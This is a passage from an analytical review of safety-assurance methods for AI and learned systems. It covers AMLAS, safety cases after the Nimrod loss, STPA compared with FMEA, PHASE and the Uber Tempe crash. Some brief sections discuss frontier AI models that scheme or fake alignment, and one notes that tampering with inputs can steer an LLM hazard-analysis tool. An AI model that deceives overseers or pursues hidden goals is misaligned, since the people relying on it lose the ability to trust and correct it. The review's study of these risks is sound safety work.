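The second stage is difficult because developers must turn a danger described in ordinary language into something a tester can measure. Hawkins and colleagues translate the requirement that a car identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position into a rule for the model. The box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The developers must then justify the translation, because a model could satisfy the rule and the car could still be dangerous. In the sepsis example, a model could reach 60% overall and still miss nearly all the smallest infants. The requirements must therefore cover robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat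 from the training data, as well as average performance.

In the third stage, the team checks that the data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. Completeness is harder to achieve. For a system that recognises 43 road signs, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, the number of combinations is

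43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

Few teams could collect good examples of every combination. The method requires them to identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

The team also divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second, but they never see the third, which independent testers use in stage five. If the developers knew the test cases, they could adjust the model to pass them without fixing its general weakness. The testers choose hard combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign. They can also use mathematical proof, but the result may mean little in practice. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving the model's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 does little to show how the model will cope with rain.

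Paterson and colleagues revised the last stage to give more weight to monitoring. The team logs its assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the inputs that the model will meet, then watches for violations and for changes that make the original requirements unsuitable. While a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer was in use, people noticed a hazard that the designers had not listed. The model could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to the hazard analysis.

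Other teams have completed the AMLAS process on systems beyond York's own examples. One team applied it to the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The first two stages were very difficult because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was. No published comparison shows that patients or passengers are safer when developers use AMLAS. The method is also narrow in scope because it takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. If the hospital has overlooked a hazard, even a perfect AMLAS case for the model will omit it.

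### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers the whole autonomous product. UL first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. The standard requires a safety case, which an assessor independent of the developers then checks. It provides long lists of mistakes to avoid and of topics that the case must address, including maintenance, the behaviour of other road users and what happens when the product leaves its operating domain. It does not set a pass mark for driving or require any particular technology.

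It also adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes, and count every entry into one, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A single entry could show that the claim needs attention, long before there are enough crashes to analyse. A company that counted only collisions would have missed the entries on Route 101.

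ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 connects ISO 26262's treatment of faults with ISO 21448's treatment of insufficient designs, and applies both to parts that learn from data. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI part, manage its data sets through their own life cycle, analyse the causes of its errors and keep checking it in use. Much of this resembles AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues list among the influences on the specification. The specification gives car makers an agreed structure for the safety argument, but they still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

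### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A recent safety case had concluded that it was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). As Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write the safety case. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and few there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, when about 40% of the risks still lacked a proper remedy, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also did not address the lack of fire suppression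 in the bay where the fire started.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry as blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case did not set out to deceive anyone, but people who believe an aircraft is safe, and whose job is to argue that it is, tend to find the evidence they need. Haddon-Cave called the results self-fulfilling prophecies and warned that a large GSN diagram can make a weak argument look rigorous.

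Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias, and it is the main criticism of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's further concern that regulators adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. A hazard analyst using STPA instead starts from the ways a command could be unsafe.

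Wilkinson agrees that the bias is real and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regulators challenge every case so hard. He considers the Nimrod case a poor guide to other cases because it came from a seriously flawed system. He adds that fixed rules have the same weakness, because a company that has followed every rule may also assume it is safe. He cites a 2003 review of the British regime, which found good support for the view that it had improved how hazards were identified and controlled. Some companies said they had never thought about their operations so systematically before writing a safety case.

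This is a good defence of safety cases with a strong regulator, but Wilkinson concedes that a safety case offers little protection without one. He also helped to build both regimes, so he is not neutral. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist on the same mailing list, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. He assumes that they don't, which is the point in dispute.

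Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but he wanted them to be short, and he wanted the armed services to write them with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing dangers instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

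Some of the frankest criticism comes from York, where researchers developed much of the theory. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the objection about confirmation bias credible and say the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost is poor. They note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, and propose comparing safety cases with the alternatives in particular settings. Until someone makes that comparison, a hospital has good reason to pay one person to build the case for its sepsis alarm and another to look for defeaters.

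### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have drafted safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. Many of these cases rest on an inability argument, in which the developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack, and argues that the model is safe to release because it failed.

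Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at York, object that such a case begins too late. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because its makers took careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety. The frontier drafts mostly concern the decision to deploy, and contain little about the choice of training data, the design of the model, the organisation that made it, or what happens between release and retirement.

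Feakins and colleagues also find construction errors. One template rests its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Another influential proposal considers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which in Leveson's terms confuses the hazard with the loss. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who decides when it has.

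To fix this, they propose basing the safety case on an ordinary risk assessment. The developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, reduces the rest, and keeps a log of what it did. A named person then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work. Their sample argument covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. For each, the developer must give evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

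This would make gaps easier to see, but the comparison with aircraft engines makes the effects of AI design decisions seem more predictable than they are. Although engineers can calculate how a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, no developer can calculate how a change in training data will affect everything a model later does. A record of careful decisions is therefore closer to the evidence that engineers accept for conventional software, where they rely on good practice instead of a failure rate. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, or covert pursuit of a hidden goal, from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate close to 1% carried over from tests to real use, a model that handles millions of tasks would still scheme thousands of times.

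Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects the safety case format altogether. He argues that it makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave condemned. But a company that wants to release a model has at least as strong a motive to find it safe as the Nimrod's manufacturers had, and the risk assessment needs outside criticism as much as the safety argument does.

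Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, think the traditional safety case fits AI badly because it assumes a precise specification, a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. There may also be no correct answer to test against, so the developer has to argue that the model is no worse than the method people used before, even if nobody ever certified that method either.

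One proposal is a library of templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case, including patterns for comparing a model with an existing system and for deciding in advance which result would be unacceptable. The proposal would also connect the claims to live measurements, so that a change in the model's behaviour triggers a review of the safety case. This matters most to organisations that build on another company's model, because the supplier may update it without notice. A hospital, for example, could then be relying on a safety case for a version it no longer runs.

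## Does analysing control find hazards that analysing failures misses?

A hospital's safety case for its sepsis alarm depends on the hazard analysis behind it. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds every hazard the older methods find, and more. If they are right, engineers could stop using FMEA and fault trees. If STPA finds new hazards but misses some that the older methods find, engineers would need to use both. The published comparisons are mostly small, and people who helped to develop STPA carried out several of them.

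### The Stuttgart experiment

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees, and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. They randomly divided 21 University of Stuttgart students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: train door controls, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to work. Each group finished by agreeing on a list of safety requirements for the software.

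| Technique | Mean recall | Mean coverage of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

Recall normally means the share of all the items to be found that a search finds. Nobody has a complete list of the safety requirements for anti-lock brakes, so the researchers divided each technique's count by the total from all three techniques. A requirement that every group missed therefore didn't lower any recall score.

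The three means also add up to exactly 1, which can happen only if no two groups wrote the same requirement for the same system, or if the researchers counted every repeat as a new requirement. Either way, 0.44 is the STPA groups' share of all the requirements the students wrote. A group that split one requirement into three would have raised its own score and lowered the others'.

Coverage is harder to inflate because it counts types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing input or missing feedback. On this measure, STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA, and both did much better than fault trees. The researchers took their list of types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws.

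Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that the differences in recall were statistically significant. But seven students agreed on each list, which counts as one result, so each technique had only three results, one for each system. The statistical test also assumes that results vary independently, but these were shares of a fixed total, so when one rises the others must fall.

The STPA groups also worked for longer. Measured per minute, their lead in recall over the FMEA groups shrinks from about 36% to about 10%. However, the FMEA groups stopped with an average of 26 minutes left, which suggests they had run out of ideas, while the STPA groups worked until close to the time limit and might have found more with more time. The experiment is modest evidence that beginners write more software requirements with STPA, but it doesn't show how an experienced FMEA team would have done.

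### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues used more experienced analysts to study a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sardar Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Armin Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at Sulaman's results.

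The FMEA produced 21 hazards and the STPA 22. The researchers counted 13 as shared and 30 as distinct, and judged the results of the two methods to be similar. (Their summary gives nine hazards found only with STPA, but their detailed list has 11. Two of Sulaman's hazards each cover two of Beer's, so 11 entries on one list match 13 on the other.)

Beer and Sulaman each found hazards that the other missed. Only Beer found that the car might fail to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA. He was also the only one to list an attacker who impersonates a sensor. Only Sulaman found that the car might brake unnecessarily, and he found three ways this could happen.

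In this case, STPA did not find everything that FMEA found. A more careful STPA analyst might have treated switching to manual braking as a command like any other and asked what happens if nobody gives it. A more careful FMEA analyst would also have listed braking without cause, which is an ordinary failure mode.

The researchers saw no major difference in the types of hazard the two analysts found. Most of the hazards that only one analyst found concerned software or components, although only Sulaman's included interactions between components. He also described causes in more detail, such as a signal that arrives late. Neither analyst found a hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has so little to do in this system. The system is therefore a poor test of STPA, which its supporters expect to do best where people and software share control.

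The small overlap suggests that both lists were incomplete. After merging the entries that match the same STPA hazard, Beer had found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and Sulaman had found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If he found the same share of all the hazards in the system, the 22 on his list imply a total of

22 ÷ (11 ÷ 19) = 38

There would then be about eight hazards that neither analyst found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish they catch again. The estimate of eight is rough and probably too low, because some hazards are obvious to everyone, which makes the analysts' findings overlap more than they would by chance.

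A hospital could reasonably conclude that two separate analyses are better than one, but not that they need to use different methods. Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can tell whether the lists differed because of the methods or the people. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two analysts who start from the same information will probably reach different results, so lists from two FMEA analysts might have overlapped just as little.

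### Second analyses of the same design

Much of the evidence that STPA finds additional hazards comes from systems that engineers had already analysed with conventional methods. In 2014 Leveson and four colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended practice, which includes FMEA, fault trees and a search for common causes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson's team identified hazards that ARP 4761 had missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations.

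Sulaman and colleagues describe two similar studies. In one, analysts applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station. They identified every cause in the fault trees that engineers had used to certify the craft, as well as others in its software and design. In the other, analysts examined a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents.

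People who had helped to develop STPA took part in all three studies. This does not make the findings wrong, because whether a requirement is missing does not depend on who notices it. They also did not have the benefit of hindsight, since they were not explaining past accidents. However, almost any competent second look at a design will find something new. To separate the effect of STPA from the effect of a second look, a new FMEA team would have to analyse the same design as well.

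*Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis* (Song, 2012), a master's thesis at McMaster University, reached a more cautious conclusion. It examined the computers that shut down the reactor in an emergency at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. The plant's operator, Ontario Power Generation, suggested the topic because it wanted to know whether newer methods could improve on its earlier analyses. Song applied STPA to one function, shutting down the reactor when its power gets too high, and compared the result with the original FMEA.

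Using STPA, Song found more hazards and more causes than the FMEA contained. For example, a failure to shut down could come not only from the computer but also from an operator switching off the automatic shutdown by mistake. But Song judged that the additional findings were "not significant" and did not affect the original conclusions. The plant's engineers had already dealt with all of these hazards through other safety analyses.

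The study covered one function, and Song lacked the documents to complete some parts of the study. The original FMEA is also confidential, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Still, the study suggests that the benefit of STPA depends on what analysis engineers have already done. A nuclear plant with several layers of analysis may gain little, while a hospital that has only a supplier's failure table for its sepsis alarm could gain much more.

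### Google's pilot

The best-known industrial example is a pilot at Google that Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021 and Mylius (2025) describes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that an STPA at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

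That is a small amount of work for a large benefit, but the engineers made the judgement after the incidents, when they knew which defects mattered. The pilot also did not include an FMEA of the same service, so it cannot show that FMEA would have missed the defects. Mylius recommends STPA but says that other systematic methods might reach similar results.

Google has since used STPA much more widely. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, say that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks and that the company has found hundreds of scenarios. Their main example is a program that reduces a service's share of computing resources when the service seems to need less. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and scheduled a large cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but nobody received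 notice of it, and it took effect and caused a significant outage.

An FMEA team could have found the wrong usage figure, because the calculation was already part of the system. The missing notice is a better argument for STPA, because nobody had built the feedback path it needed. The same is true of the diagnoses that never reach the sepsis developers.

Another Google case is less clear. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a program that copies road closures from an outside supplier to Google Maps. The program compared each new list with the previous one and sent only the changes. If an update never reached the map, the program still treated the closure as already on the map and did not resend it, so drivers would continue to see the road as open. The revised design also gives the program feedback on which closures are on the map.

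Klein and colleagues say that no component failed, but the problem starts with a lost update, which an FMEA team could have listed as a failure and then traced to its effect. Klein and colleagues also report that the STPA took 26 hours of software engineers' time at the design stage, compared with months to deal with such a defect in production. That is a good reason to look for hazards early, but any design review that caught the flaw would have saved as much time.

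### The skill an analysis needs

Opinions differ on how much skill STPA requires. Sulaman and colleagues call it a simple method that does not need very experienced analysts, although they found it hard to work out causes and remedies. But Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were not enough to teach engineers to draw a useful control structure. Deciding how much detail to include was especially difficult. Each of the seven participants in the first workshop also brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to help.

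Both accounts can be right, because Sulaman started with a detailed functional diagram of the braking system, whereas Google's engineers had to make their own. A typical control structure at Google uses 10 to 15 boxes to represent a system that may contain millions of lines of code, and much of the skill is in choosing those boxes.

Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered for the first one came, and most attendees did not then analyse their own systems. Holthaus advocates STPA, which makes these admissions more credible.

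Song points out that analysts who understand a system differently will draw different control structures and may find different hazards. An analyst who leaves the developers out of the sepsis diagram will never ask whether they hear about missed cases, however carefully the analyst completes the later steps. FMEA has a similar problem, since its results depend on how the team divides the system into parts and which failures it thinks of. Song found STPA's guidance clearer, but concluded that no method, including STPA, can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

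### Language models as analysts

Much of an STPA consists of asking the same questions about every command, which suits a language model. Mylius argues that breaking the analysis into small, documented steps makes a model's work easier to check, though this applies to other systematic methods too. A growing number of researchers have models draft losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints for an engineer to review.

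*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. A program then creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from carelessly skipping a combination, but it cannot correct a poor control structure. For example, if the model leaves out a controller, the program creates no slots for that controller's commands.

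Such tools can cause harm themselves. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to the tool itself, with the model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call among the controllers. They found, for example, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system, and that the tool might email a report that still contained errors. They derived eight rules for running the tool from these hazards, in addition to 21 rules for the analyses it writes. One of the eight rules blocks the final report until the errors are gone or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block.

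The researchers then had models analyse the tool's design and checked how many of the rules they could recover. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight of the rules for running the tool and 18 of the other 21. A weaker pair recovered three of the eight and 12 of the 21, so better models should recover more. In a separate test with 20 adversarial cases, adding the 21 rules to the model's instructions raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

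These results are encouraging for the rules, but they provide little evidence of how well the tool finds hazards. The program counted a rule as recovered if the text contained certain word patterns. On that measure, the model mentioned the most hazards of AI tools when it had no rules. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions. None of their four main findings compares the tool with expert analysts.

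Their work also showed that the measured agreement between analyses depends on how differences in wording are handled. When the same controller had different names in two models, an early version of the tool treated the models as disagreeing completely. The researchers switched to counting shared words, then found that comparing by meaning raised the measured agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Sulaman and Beer's overlap also depends on someone judging which differently worded hazards are the same.

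### A trial that could settle the question

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner want to repeat their experiment with safety experts in industry. Sulaman and colleagues propose teams of three or four analysts for each method, a system with more human involvement, and a benchmark list of hazards from experienced analysts. A benchmark would improve on pooled findings, but the experts who write it could miss the same hazards as the method they know best.

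A better standard would be incidents that have already happened but that the analysts have never heard of. A company with good records, such as Google, or a group of hospitals could supply the design documents for several systems from before the incidents. The organisers would randomly assign experienced teams to STPA or FMEA, give them equal hours, and count how many of the later incidents each team had foreseen. Famous accidents would be unsuitable because analysts would recognise them, and a language model used for the analysis could draw on accounts of them in its training data.

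Judges would have to assess the teams' findings without knowing which method had produced them. An editor would first rewrite all the findings in the same form, because a list of unsafe control actions is easy to recognise. The judges would then identify duplicate hazards and entries that described no real danger, so that a team could not win by writing the longest list.

Several teams would need to use each method on the same system. If the hazards found by two STPA teams overlap no more than those found by an STPA team and an FMEA team, the choice of analyst matters at least as much as the choice of method. The organisers could also check whether an FMEA team and an STPA team together foresee more incidents than either two FMEA teams or two STPA teams. If they do, adding the other method helps more than repeating the same one.

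Such a trial would need many experienced analysts. Suppose, for illustration, that STPA teams foresee 60% of the incidents on average and FMEA teams 45%, and that teams using the same method typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points. The organisers would then need about 17 teams for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four analysts in each team, that is about 136 people, compared with the 21 students in Stuttgart.

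## Do the methods still work when a component has learned its behaviour?

The brakes, reactor computers and online services in those comparisons mostly followed rules that engineers had written. When an analyst found a missing rule, a programmer could add it. Nobody can repair the sepsis model that way, because it learned its weights from hospital records.

Without a full specification, an analyst has nothing to check the model's output against. The developers know that the model misses some infants with sepsis, but they cannot list the kinds of infant it will miss. Retraining it on newer records can also change its output for every infant, including those it used to get right. Neural networks are even harder to analyse because they may have millions of weights with no individual meaning. In a logistic regression, developers can read each weight and see what raised an infant's score.

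The sepsis model has one defined use, so an analyst can still work out what a wrong output would do on the ward. This is much harder for a general-purpose model.

### What Dobbe would have engineers do differently

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. The first is that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For an AI engineer, this lesson mainly affects where to draw the system boundary. Dobbe's example is a model that predicts where crimes will happen. Its developers may adjust it until its outputs pass a fairness test, but if officers already make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods, they will continue to, and those arrests become data for the next version. An engineer who draws the boundary around the model will miss this loop, so Dobbe would include the police practices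 that produce the data and those that use the predictions.

Another lesson is to look for missing constraints instead of a chain of failures. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe derives two constraints from these findings. The car must prevent prolonged inattention, and its makers must either ensure that it detects predictable obstacles or restrict it to places where a missed obstacle cannot create a hazard. The makers can restrict its use without knowing why the vision system makes mistakes.

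Dobbe also warns against leaving safety to the training process. Developers train a model to score well on an objective, a single number that combines results from thousands of situations. A better score makes errors rarer overall, but it does not rule out any particular dangerous error. Dobbe therefore wants fail-safe measures outside the model, and uses four conditions to work out what those measures require. The controller must have a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe the state of the process, and an adequate model of how the process behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

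Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk scores. The scores used illegitimate inputs, and the system had no safeguards and no representation of how a false accusation affects a family. The diagnosis is convincing, but the causes of the accidents and scandals he discusses were already public when he wrote. His examples show that the concepts fit AI, but they don't show that an analyst using them would have found the problems in time.

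### PHASE: three systems, one method

Dobbe later worked with Rismani and Moon on a more direct test. They applied STPA to three AI systems in development or use, choosing systems that differ in how they learn and in how much people control them. They turned their findings into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| | Sepsis alarm | Insulin dosing | Text-to-image generation |
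|---|---|---|---|
| Learned part | A regression | A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards | A generative model that makes pictures from written prompts |
| Role of people | A clinician makes the final decision | Nobody approves each dose | Artists use it as a tool, for example to storyboard a video |
| Sources of information | A published paper and conversations with two of the developers | Regular meetings with two researchers over about eight months | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |
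| Examples of losses | Death or injury; privacy | Death or injury; quality of life; money | Creativity; diversity; reputation |

The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. In the insulin system, the agent tells a pump how much insulin to deliver and when, and a sensor reports the patient's glucose level. Rismani and colleagues examined four control actions and found 17 ways they could be unsafe, such as a dose that is too large or too late. To do this, they didn't need to know how the agent reaches its decisions. Their diagram shows that the patient cannot send feedback directly to the agent or the pump.

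They made larger changes elsewhere, starting with the losses. PHASE adds poor performance and social harms, such as injustice or a loss of diversity, to the usual deaths and injuries. Leveson and Thomas already count anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, so this changes the emphasis more than the method, but it can make an analysis much longer. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used a language model to help list the losses for a simple app that recommends hiking trails, and ended up with 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Merging similar hazards still left 50, and the paper designed controls for only three. PHASE forces analysts to choose by limiting the list to 10 losses.

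The second change was to draw separate system boundaries around stages of development and use. Rismani and colleagues did this because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. Each system had three boundaries and three control diagrams. One hazard they found at the data stage of the sepsis project was a data set containing measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Utrecht developers had excluded such measurements. Including them would have made the model score better on old records but perform worse as an early warning, so an ordinary accuracy test would have hidden the mistake. This is a strong argument for analysing development, although a bad data set, like a physician's misunderstanding, is strictly a cause and not a hazard.

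For the image generator, Rismani and colleagues drew the boundary around making and publishing one storyboard. A boundary around "use of the platform" was too vague, because people can use the platform for almost anything. When the boundary is one storyboard, someone can control the prompt, the filters that block harmful images, and the decision to publish.

PHASE also lets a component change roles, as the sepsis alarm does when a hospital requires doctors to act on it. An analyst may therefore need more than one diagram of the same equipment, and a new one when the hospital changes its rules.

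The last change is to look for new capabilities and uses that the safeguards don't cover, for instance after retraining. Rismani and colleagues call this class of loss scenario unique to AI, which overstates the difference, because ordinary software changes too and Leveson has long told operators to keep checking the assumptions behind an analysis. But a programmer who edits a rule usually knows which behaviour should change, while a developer who retrains a model may not. For example, a retrained sepsis model could miss fewer infants overall but more of the smallest ones, without any change to the control diagram or the hospital's paperwork.

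Rismani and colleagues evaluated their own adaptation of STPA. The lead author carried out the analyses, wrote the guideline based on them, and identified its benefits with her co-authors. She checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and graduate students tried the guideline. But no second team analysed the same systems with ordinary STPA, so nobody knows whether the adaptations reveal hazards that a careful analyst using ordinary STPA would miss.

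The insulin analysis also shows a weakness in the last step of STPA. Two of the seven causes listed in the analysis are a badly designed reward function and "improper design and training" of the algorithm, but a designer cannot tell from "improper training" what to change.

### DeepSTPA: looking inside the network

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to make such causes more specific in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modelled only the system in operation, not how developers had built it, and none examined the internals of the learned model.

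DeepSTPA, an extension of the hazard analysis method STPA, adds control loops for each stage of development, from preparing the data to deployment, so that an analyst can trace a wrong output back to a developer's decision. It also treats each layer of a neural network, which processes data in sequence with the other layers, as a part with its own function.

One demonstration used an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning. During development, a developer might write a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal, so the system never learns to pursue it. Inside the network, a layer that scans its input in too-large steps might discard details the car needs.

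Qi and colleagues compared their analysis with another team's STPA of emergency braking. They rated the hazards and causes found by STPA as "partial" and those found by their own method as "comprehensive", though their method took more time and was more difficult. These ratings are their own judgement, and they gave no count of hazards. The earlier analysis covered only sensors, a controller and actuators, so their larger diagram was bound to produce more causes.

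The development loops are the more useful addition, but analysts can draw them without a new method. Rismani and colleagues found a bad reward function in the insulin project by putting the developer in an ordinary control diagram, although Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify one without the added loops.

The layers are less convincing. An engineer can write down that a layer's steps are too large, but only testing will show what size is too large. Some of the resulting requirements are also routine. One is to let the system relearn from stored past experience, but the researchers' diagram of the training process already included a store for that experience.

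Hong and colleagues instead treat the learned model as an inherently unreliable part and put controls around it, such as output checks, monitoring and human oversight. An engineer can do this without explaining the model's errors. But the controls may be unreliable too. Hong and colleagues' first plan for the trail app relied on a monitoring dashboard, and when they analysed the plan they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard.

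### The human supervisor in Tempe

Uber was relying on this kind of human oversight when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The table follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
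| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle, directly in the car's path; can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
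| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Takes the wheel |

The unstable labels were dangerous because the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time the label changed. An analyst could have found this flaw without knowing why the labels changed, by asking how a wrong label would affect the path prediction.

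After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the earlier positions and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the simulation does not show how much the change to path prediction alone would have helped.

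After the one-second delay, the software would still brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, not to make one less severe. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police found in tests that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from that speed in about 21 metres. If the car had braked fully at once, it would have avoided her or hit her much more slowly, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

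The design relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. The operator could have helped only by noticing the danger herself, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

Dobbe's four conditions help to explain why this safeguard was weak. The operator had a goal, which was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and she could brake. But the tablet in the car showed her only the route and the car's movement, not that the software was having difficulty identifying something ahead. She had also completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which probably led her to overestimate what it could handle.

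She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Investigators call this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it usually works.

Uber's managers had reason to expect operators to use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, although they rarely checked the in-car video unless someone had reported a problem. During the same period they removed the second operator from each car. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. It knew that people crossed roads away from crossings, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators for this. Its software could not anticipate the hazard, and the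 company relied on training its operators, which is one of the weakest kinds of remedy.

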